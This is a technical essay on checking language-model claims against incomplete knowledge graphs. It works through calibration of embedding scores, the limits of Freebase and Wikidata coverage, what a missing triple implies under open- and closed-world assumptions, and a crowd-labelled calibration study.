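The base rate affects a simple accept-or-flag checker as much as it affects probabilities. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker that flags 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones will flag 40 false claims and 190 true ones. These rates are not especially pessimistic, since embedding models labelled about 80% of the triples correctly in CoDEx-M's test with hard negatives.

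The checker flags 40 of the 50 false claims and 190 of the 950 true ones, so 17% of its 230 flags are correct. If only 200 of the 1,000 claims were true, the checker would raise 680 flags at the same rates, and 94% of them would be correct. A user who saw only the flags would judge the same checker very differently in the two cases.

Accuracy is also misleading here. The checker labels 800 of the first 1,000 claims correctly, but accepting every claim would get 950 right. For half of its flags to be right while it still finds the same 40 errors, the checker could flag only 40 of the true claims, or about 4%.

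The checker may still be worth using. Of the 770 claims it doesn't flag, only 10 (1.3%) are false, compared with 5% of all the claims. Someone who looked up the 230 flagged claims would find 40 errors, while 230 claims chosen at random would contain about 12. But a checker that deleted the flagged claims from the answer would remove almost five true statements for every false one.

Calibrated probabilities help a user choose between these uses, because the user can set the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is. Flores and colleagues describe this for medical decisions, where missing a disease and treating a healthy person do different amounts of harm. If missing a false claim is ten times as bad as looking up a true one, it is worth looking up any claim with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being false. The claim about Lorentsen has a 0.83 probability of being true, so its 0.17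 chance of being false is high enough to make it worth looking up.

### Calibrating a ranking

Isotonic regression did well on single triples but badly on ranking in *KGE Calibrator* (2025). In that paper, Yang, Timilsina and Curry tested nine standard calibration methods on queries with a missing head or tail, using TransE, ComplEx, DistMult and RotatE on four datasets. Five of the methods substantially damaged the rankings. On FB15K, isotonic regression reduced TransE's MRR from 0.731 to 0.615 and worsened the right answer's average rank from 40 to 982. Platt scaling and temperature scaling left both figures unchanged.

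The difference comes mainly from the task. Triple classification uses one staircase for all triples, and since it never falls, it can't put a lower-scoring triple above a higher-scoring one. It can create ties, but a tie between two very implausible triples doesn't change their classification when both are below the threshold. Such ties matter in a ranking. For TransE on WN18RR, a dataset drawn from WordNet, over 99% of the uncalibrated probabilities were below 0.0001, and the order among these determines where many right answers rank.

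Yang and colleagues also treated every entity as its own class and ran isotonic regression as a yes-or-no problem for each. WN18RR has 40,943 entities but only 3,034 triples for calibration, so most entities are never the correct tail in those data. According to the scikit-learn guide, calibration is ineffective for a class without positive examples. This fits the results, since TransE's MRR on WN18RR fell from 0.223 to 0.102. Matrix scaling, which learns a weight for every pair of entities, did worst on FB15K, with an MRR of 0.038. Guo and colleagues had already found that it failed on image data with hundreds of classes.

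The new method, KGE Calibrator, has three parts. It first applies the softmax to each query's scores and sorts the candidates by probability. It then finds the position in the sorted lists where probabilities change most from one place to the next, and keeps only each query's probability at that position, which greatly reduces the data needed for calibration.

Next, the method divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and learns a separate temperature for each. A query's retained probability selects the bin, and the method divides all of that query's probabilities by the square of the bin's temperature. In one of the researchers' examples, the retained probability is 0.4 and the temperature is 1.5, so the method divides by 2.25. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.18, 0.27 and 0.09, which keeps them in the same order. Another softmax then makes the results add up to 1.

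The method learns the temperatures by minimising the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to get from the model's prediction to the right answer. Yang and colleagues chose this because the more common measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, can become unstable when thousands of candidates have probabilities near zero.

KGE Calibrator preserved the rankings and took about 5 seconds on average, compared with over 11 hours for Platt scaling. Its average ECE across the models and datasets was 0.388, compared with 0.457 without calibration and 0.397 for the next best method, which uses a neural network to choose the temperature. KGE Calibrator reduced ECE from 0.224 to 0.094 for RotatE on FB15K-237, but increased it from 0.265 to 0.280 for TransE on WN18RR, where the neural-network method reduced it to 0.013.

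An average error of 0.388 is still very large, because it means the model's confidence in its top answer differed from its accuracy by almost 39 percentage points. The evaluation also used the closed-world assumption. Safavi, Koutra and Meij (2020) found in *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* that calibration works much better under this assumption than under the open-world assumption. Yang and colleagues list fact verification among the uses they have not tested.

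Better calibration of this kind may also not give a checker what it needs. In one of their examples, the query is for a member of NATO. After calibration, the Netherlands has a probability of 0.28, the European Union 0.14 and NATO itself 0.38. The probabilities add up to 1, so they can't be high for all 32 NATO members. A checker that used them would give the true claim that the Netherlands is a member a probability of only 0.28.

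## What a missing triple shows about a claim

The graph has no triple for the claim that Hedda Lorentsen was born in Bergen, and a checker can consider this along with the plausibility score. How much the missing triple counts against the claim depends mainly on completeness, the share of true facts of a given kind that the graph records. If a graph lists every winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, a physicist who is not on the list did not win. A missing birthplace is much weaker evidence, because many graphs lack the birthplaces of most people in them.

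### How complete knowledge graphs are

Dong and colleagues report that in October 2013, 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded birthplace and 75% had no recorded nationality. Birthplace was missing this often even though, as Nickel and colleagues point out, it was a mandatory property in Freebase's design.

Freebase has since closed, and Wikidata is now the natural comparison. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) examined data on 6.5 million people, downloaded in August 2026. Wikidata had a gender for 80% of them, a citizenship for 38%, a birthplace for 36% and an ethnic group for 1.2%. It therefore lacked a birthplace for 64%, not much better than Freebase 13 years earlier.

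The figures are very different for well-known people. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (Haider, Cypionka and Teich, 2026) covers all 4,325 people who spoke in the Bundestag between 1949 and 2021. Wikidata had a citizenship for 99.6% of them and a birthplace for 99.5%, but an award for only 40%, a place of education for 24%, an employer for 10%, a spouse for 6% and a father for 4%. Everyone has a father, so even for these speakers Wikidata is missing about 96% of fathers. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 2% of all people in Wikidata had a recorded father in 2016.

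The share of people with a recorded value equals completeness only if everyone has exactly one value, as with birthplaces. A person with no recorded spouse may never have married, and a person with one recorded award may have won ten others. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a graph that lists two of Marie Curie's 37 awards. Curie would count as having a recorded award, but the list is only 5% complete.

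Completeness also varies within a relation. Galárraga and colleagues found that in 2016, DBpedia had only 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, an award in distributed computing. Its list of Nobel laureates was presumably much closer to complete. A checker that used one completeness figure for all awards would give too much weight to a missing Dijkstra Prize and too little to a missing Nobel Prize.

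### The weight of a missing triple

Bayes' rule shows how much a missing triple should change the odds of a claim:

new odds = old odds × P(missing if the claim is true) / P(missing if the claim is false).

Suppose for now that every recorded triple is true and that the graph is equally likely to record any true fact of a given kind. A false claim is then certain to be missing, so the lower probability is 1. If c is completeness, a true claim is missing with probability 1 − c. The rule becomes

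new odds = old odds × (1 − c).

This works for relations with many values, such as awards. Suppose a language model says Lorentsen won a certain award, and the claim has a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9, before we check the graph. If the graph records 29% of awards, the same share as Freebase records of birthplaces, a missing triple lowers the odds to 9 × 0.71 = 6.39 and the probability to 0.86. If the graph records 99% of awards, the odds fall to 0.09 and the probability to 0.08.

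| Completeness | Factor | Probability after starting at 0.5 | After starting at 0.9 | After starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 29% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The table also shows that checking a more reliable language model requires a more complete graph. If a claim starts with a probability p above one half, its absence from the graph makes it more likely false than true only if completeness exceeds 2 − 1/p. This threshold is about 89% when p is 0.9 and 95% when p is 0.95. Few of the relations that Haider and colleagues measured come close to these thresholds, even though the people were well known.

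The relevant measure of a graph's completeness is the share of true claims of the kind the language model makes that are in the graph, which may be higher than the share of all true facts. If a language model mentions one of Curie's awards, it will probably be a Nobel Prize rather than an honorary degree, and the graph's editors have probably favored the Nobel Prizes too. A checker can measure this share by taking a sample of the model's claims that people have found to be true and counting how many are in the graph.

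### Relations with a single value

The calculation changes for birthplaces because a person has only one. Let r be the probability that the graph records a person's birthplace, and assume that r does not depend on the place. The probability that Lorentsen's entry has no birthplace is then 1 − r whether she was born in Bergen or Trondheim. The factor is therefore 1, and the claim is as likely as it was before.

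A missing triple doesn't show whether a claim is true, however complete the graph is. Wikidata has a birthplace for 99.5% of the Bundestag speakers, but the lack of one for the other 22 doesn't show where any of them were born.

The factor of 1 − c still applies to a checker that searches only for the exact triple (Hedda Lorentsen, born in, Bergen), because when the search fails, the checker cannot tell whether her entry has no birthplace or a different one. A checker that reads the entry can do better, since only a different birthplace counts against the claim and a missing one has no weight.

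Real graphs contain errors, so an entry that gives Trondheim as Lorentsen's birthplace doesn't prove the claim about Bergen false. The more accurate the graph, the stronger the evidence against the claim. Suppose 99% of recorded birthplaces are correct, the estimated accuracy of Freebase as a whole. If the claim about Bergen is true, the entry gives a different city only when it is wrong, so it multiplies the claim's odds by about 0.01 and lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.08. With an accuracy of 95%, the probability falls only to 0.31. Nickel and colleagues report an estimate of just over 95% for YAGO2, another large graph.

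Mistakes in linking names can further weaken a contradiction as evidence against a claim. If the linker selects the wrong person 5% of the time and the graph is 99% accurate, the lookup will return a different birthplace for about 6% of true claims. A contradiction then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.9 to 0.35. For people who share a name with someone more famous, linking errors could easily matter more than errors in the graph.

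Two birthplaces can differ without conflicting. Dong and colleagues tried to enforce the rule that a person has one birthplace by making the candidates' probabilities add up to 1. This did not work very well, because the candidates often described the same place at different levels of detail. For example, Barack Obama was born in both Honolulu and Hawaii. A checker therefore needs to know which places contain which others before it treats two birthplaces as a contradiction.

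A missing triple in an incomplete graph never proves that a claim is false. It is often no evidence against the claim, and it is strong evidence only where the graph is highly complete.

### Gaps are not random

The derivation assumed that the graph is equally likely to record any true fact of a given kind. Kronk tested whether gaps in Wikidata are completely random and rejected that hypothesis for all seven relations examined, including gender, citizenship, birthplace and occupation. With data on millions of people, the test can detect even a trivial departure from randomness, so the size of the differences between groups is more informative than the test result.

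Completeness differs most between famous and obscure entities. *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities* (2020) describes knowledge graphs as overwhelmingly incomplete on less popular entities. The birthplace figures fit this description, with a birthplace recorded for 99.5% of people who spoke in the Bundestag and 36% of people in general.

The type of entity matters too. In *SQuIREL*, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) measured how detailed Wikidata's entries are, using features such as references, qualifiers and links from other entries. They classed the entries for 48% of the Brazilian oil paintings in their sample as thin, but none of those for the French ones. An entry with few details probably also lacks many facts, although the study measured detail, not completeness.

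A group can be rare in a graph without having less complete entries. Kronk found that women make up only 29% of the people whose gender Wikidata records. But *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites evidence that the entries for men and women are of similar quality. If so, a missing triple about a woman who has an entry deserves about the same weight as one about a man.

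A graph's average completeness can mislead when completeness varies widely between groups. Suppose a graph records 90% of the awards won by well-known scientists and 10% of those won by obscure ones, and that each group has won the same number. Average completeness is 50%, so a missing triple would reduce the probability that a claimed award is real from 0.9 to 0.82. Using each group's own completeness gives the correct result, which is 0.47 for a well-known scientist and 0.89 for an obscure one. Nine-tenths of the missing awards belong to obscure scientists, so the average overstates the evidence against most of the true claims that are missing.

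Gaps also cluster within entries. Suppose a language model lists five awards for Lorentsen and the graph has none of them. With a completeness of 29%, multiplying the odds by 0.71 five times would reduce each claim's probability from 0.9 to 0.62. But if nobody has ever entered her awards, one omission explains all five gaps, and the other four missing triples add almost no evidence beyond the first.

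A missing triple may still correlate with errors, since language models probably make more mistakes about obscure people and graphs have more gaps for them. But this correlation does not make the gap additional evidence. If Lorentsen is known to be obscure, a checker should already start with a lower probability for claims about her. Lowering it again because her entry has few triples would count her obscurity twice.

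#### When recording depends on the value

A missing birthplace has a factor of 1 only if editors are equally likely to record any birthplace. Suppose they record the birthplaces of 40% of Norwegian scientists born in cities and 20% of those born in villages, and that half of the places where Lorentsen might otherwise have been born are cities. If she was born in Bergen, the probability of a missing triple is 0.6. If she was born elsewhere, it is 0.7 on average. The factor is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, which reduces a probability of 0.5 to 0.46. For a claim that she was born in a village, the factor would be 0.8/0.7, so the missing triple would make the claim slightly more likely.

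Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on other recorded information, such as how many Wikipedia pages a person has, and "missing not at random" if they depend on the missing value itself. In Kronk's analysis, birthplaces and citizenships looked more like data missing at random, while ethnic groups and sexual orientation looked more like data missing not at random. However, Kronk notes that the data can't prove which description is right, because that would require seeing the missing values.

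Kronk also found that only 2.5% of classifiable birthplaces were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4%. This gap does not necessarily mean that editors neglect rural birthplaces. Kronk could not classify another 508,270 birthplaces, often because Wikidata had no coordinates for them, and many of these may be villages. If all of them were rural, the share would rise to about 24%. People born in cities may also be more likely to have a Wikidata entry, which would lower the rural share even if editors filled in all entries equally completely.

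Sexual orientation is a clearer case. Wikidata records it for 0.23% of people, and about 76% of the recorded values are non-heterosexual, compared with 12% in the surveys Kronk used. If the people in Wikidata resemble those in the surveys, editors have recorded the orientation of about 1.5% of non-heterosexual people and 0.07% of heterosexual people. The first rate is more than 20 times the second, but a missing value still multiplies the odds that someone is non-heterosexual by only 0.985/0.999, or about 0.99. When editors record a relation for hardly anyone, a missing value is almost no evidence about the true one, even if editors strongly favour some values.

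### Claims that the sources neither support nor contradict

A large audit of a language model's writing shows how a claim can be missing from a reference source without being false. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, wrote articles on the subjects linked from it, and kept following links from each new set of articles. The subjects became more obscure with each step.

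Another language model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. It marked each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. The table shows the results by the number of links from Vannevar Bush, counting only subjects with a Wikipedia article.

| Links from the start | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
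|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of supported claims fell from 94% to 56%, with unverifiable claims making up almost all of the difference. Refuted claims never exceeded 2%. A checker that treated every unsupported claim as false would have reported a sharp rise in errors without evidence from Wikipedia's articles.

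Other sources supported many claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted. Saeed and Razniewski also searched 133 selected websites, including those of governments, academic publishers and news agencies. Of 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, 311 had usable pages on these sites. The pages supported 57.6% of the claims about those subjects and refuted 0.6%. A checker that relied on Wikipedia under the closed-world assumption would have rejected all of these claims.

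*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a second paper on the same encyclopedia, examines an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims. The other six could not be verified there, but the selected websites supported five of them.

The low refuted rate does not prove that the unverifiable claims were true. A source can refute a claim only if it contains conflicting information, and a short article contains less information. Wikipedia refuted about 1.3% of the claims it could settle at two links from the start, and 3.5% at six links. The model may therefore have made more mistakes about obscure subjects, though far fewer than the fall in supported claims would suggest. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model was not stating more falsehoods as the subjects became more obscure. In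 their second paper, they say that the evidence cannot distinguish little-known facts from plausible inventions. This more cautious conclusion fits the data better.

The automatic judge also made mistakes. A person reviewed 99 of its Wikipedia-based verdicts, 33 each of supported, refuted and unverifiable, and judged 37 of the claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. The judge seems to have applied the refuted label too readily, although it may also have missed some refuted claims among the much larger number it labeled supported or unverifiable.

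The audit used text rather than the kind of graph a link-prediction checker uses. Graphs usually record much less about a subject than an encyclopedia article does, so even more of the same claims would probably have been missing from a graph. The proportions may also differ for current models, since GPT-5-mini is older and smaller.

### When a checker can call a claim false

To mark a claim as refuted, a checker needs either a recorded fact that conflicts with it or a good reason to think the graph would contain the claim if it were true. Several rules and kinds of data can provide such a fact or reason.

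#### The local closed-world assumption

The local closed-world assumption is that if a graph has at least one answer for a head and relation, it has all of them. If Lorentsen's entry listed Trondheim as her birthplace, the claim that she was born in Bergen would be false under this assumption. Her entry lists no birthplace, so the assumption correctly leaves the claim undecided.

The rule fails when a list is incomplete. Dong and colleagues note that Freebase often listed about five actors for a film, while most films have a cast of 10 to 20. If a film has 15 actors and Freebase lists five, applying the rule would mark ten true claims as false. Galárraga and colleagues give the example of a graph that lists one of Barack Obama's two children, where a true claim naming the other child would be marked false.

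The local closed-world assumption can fail badly even when almost every entry has a value for the property in question, such as languages spoken. Wikidata records at least one language for 99.9% of the Bundestag speakers, but it lists English for only about 1% of them. Haider and colleagues attribute this to incomplete recording. A checker that applied the assumption would conclude that almost nobody who spoke in the German parliament over seven decades could speak English.

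Dong and colleagues used the rule to label triples as true or false for training and testing. To check its effect, they also tested against human labels for 1,000 triples from each of ten relations, discarding the 305 triples whose truth they could not determine. The link-prediction models scored a random true triple above a random false one 94% of the time with the rule's labels, but 84% of the time with human labels. For the software that extracted facts from web pages, the figure fell only from 87% to 85%.

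Dong and colleagues consider these differences small enough to justify the rule. That is reasonable for training, where some wrong labels do little harm. But the fall was much larger for link prediction, perhaps because the rule takes its labels from the same graph the models learn from. Test results based on the rule may therefore make a link-prediction checker look better than it is.

*Start from Zero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related rule for evaluating predicted triples. If the graph already links two entities by one relation, the rule treats any sufficiently different relation between them as false. Two relations count as similar if they share enough of their entity pairs, so "has father" does not rule out "has parent". The rule would be risky for checking claims. Lorentsen's entry lists the University of Oslo as her employer, so the rule could reject a claim that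 she studied there, although many academics work where they studied.

#### Completeness statements

A more direct solution is to state which parts of a graph are complete. Razniewski, Suchanek and Nutt called for such statements in *But What Do We Actually Know?* (2016). They noted that a graph may list Malia and Sasha as Barack Obama's children without indicating whether he has others. If the list were marked as complete, a checker could reject any other name.

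Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues give examples of completeness statements from existing websites. IMDb, a film database, has a statement that its cast list for *Gandhi* is complete, and Wikipedia has one for its list of Argentina's Nobel laureates. If the statement about *Gandhi* is correct, completeness is 100%, the factor is 0, and any claim that an unlisted actor appeared in the film is false. Such statements solve the problem of partial cast lists only for films that someone has checked.

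A stated total can also show whether a list is complete. If a source says that Curie won 37 awards and the graph lists 37, the list is complete, but if the graph lists only two, a missing award is very weak evidence against a claim that she won it. Wikidata's property for a person's number of children is filled in for 5.4% of the Bundestag speakers, while 4.1% have at least one child listed by name. Some entries therefore give a number of children but no names, so a checker can be sure that those lists are incomplete.

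Completeness statements can become outdated. For example, Argentina's list of laureates would be incomplete as soon as another Argentine won. These statements also depend on exactly what the list is meant to cover, such as whether a list of someone's awards includes school prizes. A checker should therefore look at the statement's date and scope before using it.

Where nobody has stated whether a list of facts is complete, software can estimate whether it is. Galárraga and colleagues tested several signals on Wikidata and YAGO. One was popularity, which they defined as being among the 5% of entities with the most recorded facts. Another was whether the list had changed between versions of the graph. Other recorded facts can also help, since a graph that records a person's Nobel Prize probably also records where the person studied. A program then learned rules from examples that people had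 labelled complete or incomplete. One rule was that a person with two recorded parents has no others.

According to a summary by Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, simple rules like the local closed-world assumption worked very well for relations that everyone has, with one or a few values, such as birthplace, nationality and gender. Popularity was a reliable sign of completeness, but it missed many complete lists about less popular entities. The combined method had an F1 score of at least 90% for nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was spouses, because it was hard to predict whether someone had been married to anyone else. These estimates are more useful for well-known people than for someone like Lorentsen, whose few recorded facts give the method little to use.

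#### Single-value and type constraints

A single-value constraint limits an entity to one tail for a relation. This makes the local closed-world assumption valid for that relation, so if the graph has a person's correct birthplace, any other place is wrong unless it contains that birthplace or lies within it.

A checker can reject true claims if it treats a relation as single-valued when it is not. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues use a sample graph that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits her Russian and French citizenships. A checker that allowed only one citizenship per person would reject the true claim that Curie was a French citizen.

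Galárraga and colleagues measure how close a relation is to having one value per head by dividing the number of its heads by the number of its triples. The result is 1 if every head has one tail. They describe citizenship as close to 1, but Kronk counted 5.18 million citizenship statements for 2.49 million people in Wikidata, which gives 0.48, or about two citizenships per person. Some of these were probably held in succession rather than at the same time, since the entries of Bundestag speakers include citizenships of the German Reich and East Germany. Either way, one recorded citizenship is a poor reason to reject a claim that the person has or had another.

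A relation that has only one value at a time can still have several over the years. A copy of Freebase from 2014 that named Larry Page as Google's chief executive would contradict the true claim that Sundar Pichai took over in 2015. The checker would need dates, which plain triples lack. Wikidata's *Help:Statements* also lets editors enter several values where they would expect only one, so a checker that stopped at the first value could reject a claim that matched the second.

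Type constraints, such as the rule that people marry only people, are among the few rules that can refute a claim about an almost empty entry. They can't refute the claim that Lorentsen was born in Bergen, because Bergen is a place.

An entity's membership in a narrower class can also rule out a claim about it. Galárraga and colleagues use the example of living people, who have no date of death. If a graph classifies someone as living, a checker could reject a claim that the person died in 1998. It would also reject a true report that the person died last week if no editor had updated the entry.

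#### Negative statements and "no value"

Some graphs can record directly that something is false. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues give the example that Stephen Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics. A checker could use this statement to refute the claim that he did, without knowing whether the graph lists all his awards.

The number of possible negative statements is practically unlimited, so a graph can hold only a small selection. Researchers look for ones that people would find informative, such as that Switzerland is not in the European Union. These may suit a checker well, since a language model might get a surprising negative fact wrong. But the selection will never cover most false claims, and some of the statements can become false, as when a living physicist without a Nobel Prize wins one.

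Wikidata's "no value" is a broader kind of negative statement. The entry for Queen Elizabeth I of England has "no value" for children, which means she had none. That statement refutes any claim that names a child of hers, whereas the statement about Hawking refutes only one claim. If the children field were empty, a checker would have no basis for judging such claims.

"No value" is still an editor's claim and can be wrong. A draft explanation on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata developers discuss their work, describes it as what the community believes based on a reference. The claim can also become outdated, for example if a person with no children later has one.

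Editors sometimes confuse "no value" with "unknown value", which means that a value exists but the entry doesn't identify it. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, a contributor gives dates of birth as an example, since every real person has one even if nobody knows it. A checker that finds "no value" for a real person's date of birth or birthplace should therefore treat that value as a mistake. If Lorentsen's entry gave her birthplace as "unknown value", the claim that she was born in Bergen would still be undetermined.

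## What calibrated scores mean when the graph omits true facts

Calibration with synthetic negatives treats triples missing from the graph as false, even though many of them are true. Suppose a checker calibrated this way assigns a probability of 0.20 to the claim that Hedda Lorentsen was born in Bergen. The calibration data only indicated which triples the graph contains, so 0.20 estimates how often the graph includes claims with that score. A much larger share of those claims could be true, so 0.20 doesn't mean this one is probably false.

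### From "recorded" to "true"

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to convert one probability into the other. They worked with a database of over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. It listed only proteins that belonged there, but not yet all of them. A knowledge graph is incomplete in the same way.

They assume that everything in the database is correct and that every true case has the same chance, c, of being in it. A graph then contains a claim only if the claim is true and someone recorded it. Among claims with the same score,

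P(recorded) = c × P(true), and so P(true) = P(recorded)/c.

Here c is the graph's completeness. If c is 0.29, the share of people in Freebase with a recorded birthplace, a claim with a calibrated score of 0.20 has a probability of 0.20/0.29 ≈ 0.69 of being true.

Counting gives the same result. Suppose 1,000 birthplace claims have this score and 690 are true. The graph records 29% of the true ones, or 200. Calibration counts those 200 as true and the other 800 as false, although 490 of the 800 are true.

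A well-calibrated score of this kind can never exceed c, because even a claim that is certainly true has only probability c of being in the graph. With c at 0.29, a checker that rejected everything below 0.5 would reject every claim. Elkan and Noto instead set the threshold at half of c, which is 0.145 here. Dividing every score by c doesn't change the order of the claims.

The 0.69 is the probability before anyone looks for the claim in the graph. If a lookup shows that the exact triple is missing, only the group of 800 remains, and 61% of those claims are true. In general,

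P(true, given that the triple is missing) = (1 − c)/c × P(recorded)/(1 − P(recorded)).

This figure is right for an award. But an empty birthplace field is no evidence against the claim, so the probability for Lorentsen stays at 0.69.

All of this requires calibration data in which recorded and missing claims appear in their natural proportions. If a researcher calibrates on equal numbers of recorded triples and synthetic negatives, a score of 0.20 no longer estimates how often the graph records such claims, and dividing it by c is meaningless. The researcher could instead calibrate on a sample of the language model's own claims, after checking which ones the graph records. The researcher would also have to leave those recorded triples out of the embedding model's training data.

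The checker also needs a value for c. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the calibrated scores of recorded cases that were not in the training data. In an artificial example where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.193 from 20 cases. But their proof assumes that the features of a recorded case leave no doubt that it is true, and an embedding model's score for a birthplace leaves plenty of doubt. Suppose the scores of recorded birthplaces make them 70% likely to be true on average. Their average calibrated score would be 0.7 × 0.29 ≈ 0.20. The method would use 0.20 as c, and the claim about Bergen would appear almost certain. It is safer to measure c on claims that people have confirmed.

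### When the chance of recording varies

A single value of c is rarely realistic. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that real data often violate this assumption, and replaces c with a propensity score, the chance that a true case is recorded given its features. For a knowledge graph, those features might include the relation and how famous the person is.

The table shows what happens if a graph records 90% of the awards won by well-known scientists and 10% of those won by obscure ones, and a checker divides every score by the average recording rate, 0.5.

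| Claimed award | P(true) | Chance of recording | Calibrated score | Score divided by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known scientist, plausible award | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Well-known scientist, doubtful award | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Obscure scientist, plausible award | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The first result is not a possible probability. The other two are in the wrong order, because the doubtful claim about the well-known scientist ranks above the plausible claim about the obscure one. Differences in coverage between relations cause the same problem. If a graph records 10% of employers and 99% of birthplaces, a calibrated score of 0.09 means that a claim about an employer is 90% likely to be true, but a claim about a birthplace is only 9% likely.

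Schouterden, Bekker and colleagues, in *Unifying Knowledge Base Completion with PU Learning to Mitigate the Observation Bias* (2022), study how to estimate the share of a rule's predictions that are true, for rules such as one predicting that the spouses of Oscar winners live in the United States. The share of predictions recorded in the graph equals the share that are true multiplied by the average chance that a true one is recorded. If that chance is the same for every fact with a given relation, the estimates for all the relation's rules shrink by the same factor, and the rules keep their order. If one rule applies mostly to famous people and another mostly to obscure ones, their estimates shrink by different factors, and dividing both by the same number can't correct them.

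They correct for this by weighting each recorded prediction by one divided by its chance of being recorded, so an award with a chance of 0.1 counts as ten awards. They find that this can help even when the chances are only rough estimates. The same weights could be used to calibrate embedding scores, but a few facts with very small chances of being recorded could have weights large enough to dominate the result.

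Shihab and colleagues build the distinction into the training of an embedding model. Their system, BLADE, estimates a probability p that a triple is true and a separate probability ρ that the graph would record it if it were. It calculates ρ from the relation and how many connections the two entities have. During training, a missing triple adds a penalty of −log(1 − ρp). If p is 0.9, the penalty is 2.30 when ρ is 1 and 0.09 when ρ is 0.1. Training therefore does little to lower the model's probability for a triple that the graph would probably have omitted even if it were true.

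To test this, they removed true triples from the training graph and ranked them against false ones. Ranking by p alone gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.722, and using ρ as well raised it to 0.805. This is a substantial gain, but they had removed the triples themselves and chosen the settings for ρ using other triples removed in the same way, whereas editors may leave out facts for quite different reasons.

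Even a better model of this kind could not separate p, the probability that a claim is true, from ρ, the probability that a true claim is recorded, because the graph reveals only their product. A product of 0.09 fits both a claim that is probably true but of a kind seldom recorded (0.9 × 0.1) and one that is probably false but of a kind that editors nearly always record when true (0.1 × 0.9). Shihab and colleagues therefore treat ρ as a useful stand-in and not as a measurement of how real graphs omit facts. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, makes the general point that learning from recorded cases requires additional assumptions if nobody knows how they came to be recorded. For a fact checker, the practical alternative is to pay people to find out which missing claims are true.

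### An experiment with human labels

Safavi and colleagues did this for a set of predictions by TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and TransH, a variant of TransE. The models had to name the relation between two given entities, as in (Marie Curie, ?, Warsaw). The researchers chose this task because two entities usually have only one relation between them, whereas a query for an entity can have many right answers.

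They first calibrated the models under the closed-world assumption, using FB15K-Wiki, a set of Freebase triples with 14,290 entities and 773 relations. They recommend doing this with vector scaling, which multiplies each relation's score by a weight and adds a constant, both specific to that relation, before the softmax. Vector scaling reduced the expected calibration error to between 1.8% and 3.1%, so the models were very well calibrated by this measure. Their top prediction matched the recorded relation 86% to 91% of the time.

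They then took each model's top answer to a query and kept the resulting triple only if it was missing from the graph and the model gave it a probability of at least 0.80. Five crowd workers judged each of 1,152 of these triples, written out as a sentence such as "The capital of the Holy Roman Empire is or was Regensburg", and had to cite a page on Wikidata or Wikipedia. The majority verdict decided whether the triple was true, and agreement between the workers was fairly high.

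| Model | Calibration error if missing means false | Calibration error with human labels | Share true with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.795 → 0.026 | no predictions → 0.234 | no predictions → 59% |
| TransH | 0.177 → 0.031 | no predictions → 0.307 | no predictions → 52% |
| DistMult | 0.104 → 0.018 | 0.618 → 0.344 | 31% → 51% |
| ComplEx | 0.055 → 0.024 | 0.540 → 0.291 | 29% → 58% |
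| All four | not reported | 0.548 → 0.296 | 30% → 55% |

The arrows show the change from before vector scaling to after it. "No predictions" means that no prediction had a probability of at least 0.80 until calibration raised the model's scores. Overall, calibration cut the error on missing triples from 0.548 to 0.296, but predictions with a probability of at least 0.80 were still true only 55% of the time. Calibration also changed which predictions reached 0.80, so the rise from 30% to 55% does not show an improvement on the same triples.

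These results seem to conflict with Elkan and Noto's formula, which implies that probabilities calibrated against the graph should be too low. The way the researchers selected the triples probably explains much of the difference. Suppose 1,000 top answers each have a probability of 0.85 and the graph records 850 of them, as good calibration requires. Only the 150 missing from the graph could go to the crowd workers. If 55% of those are true, about 933 of the 1,000 answers are true. A probability of 0.85 is then too low for the whole group but much too high for the 150 missing answers.

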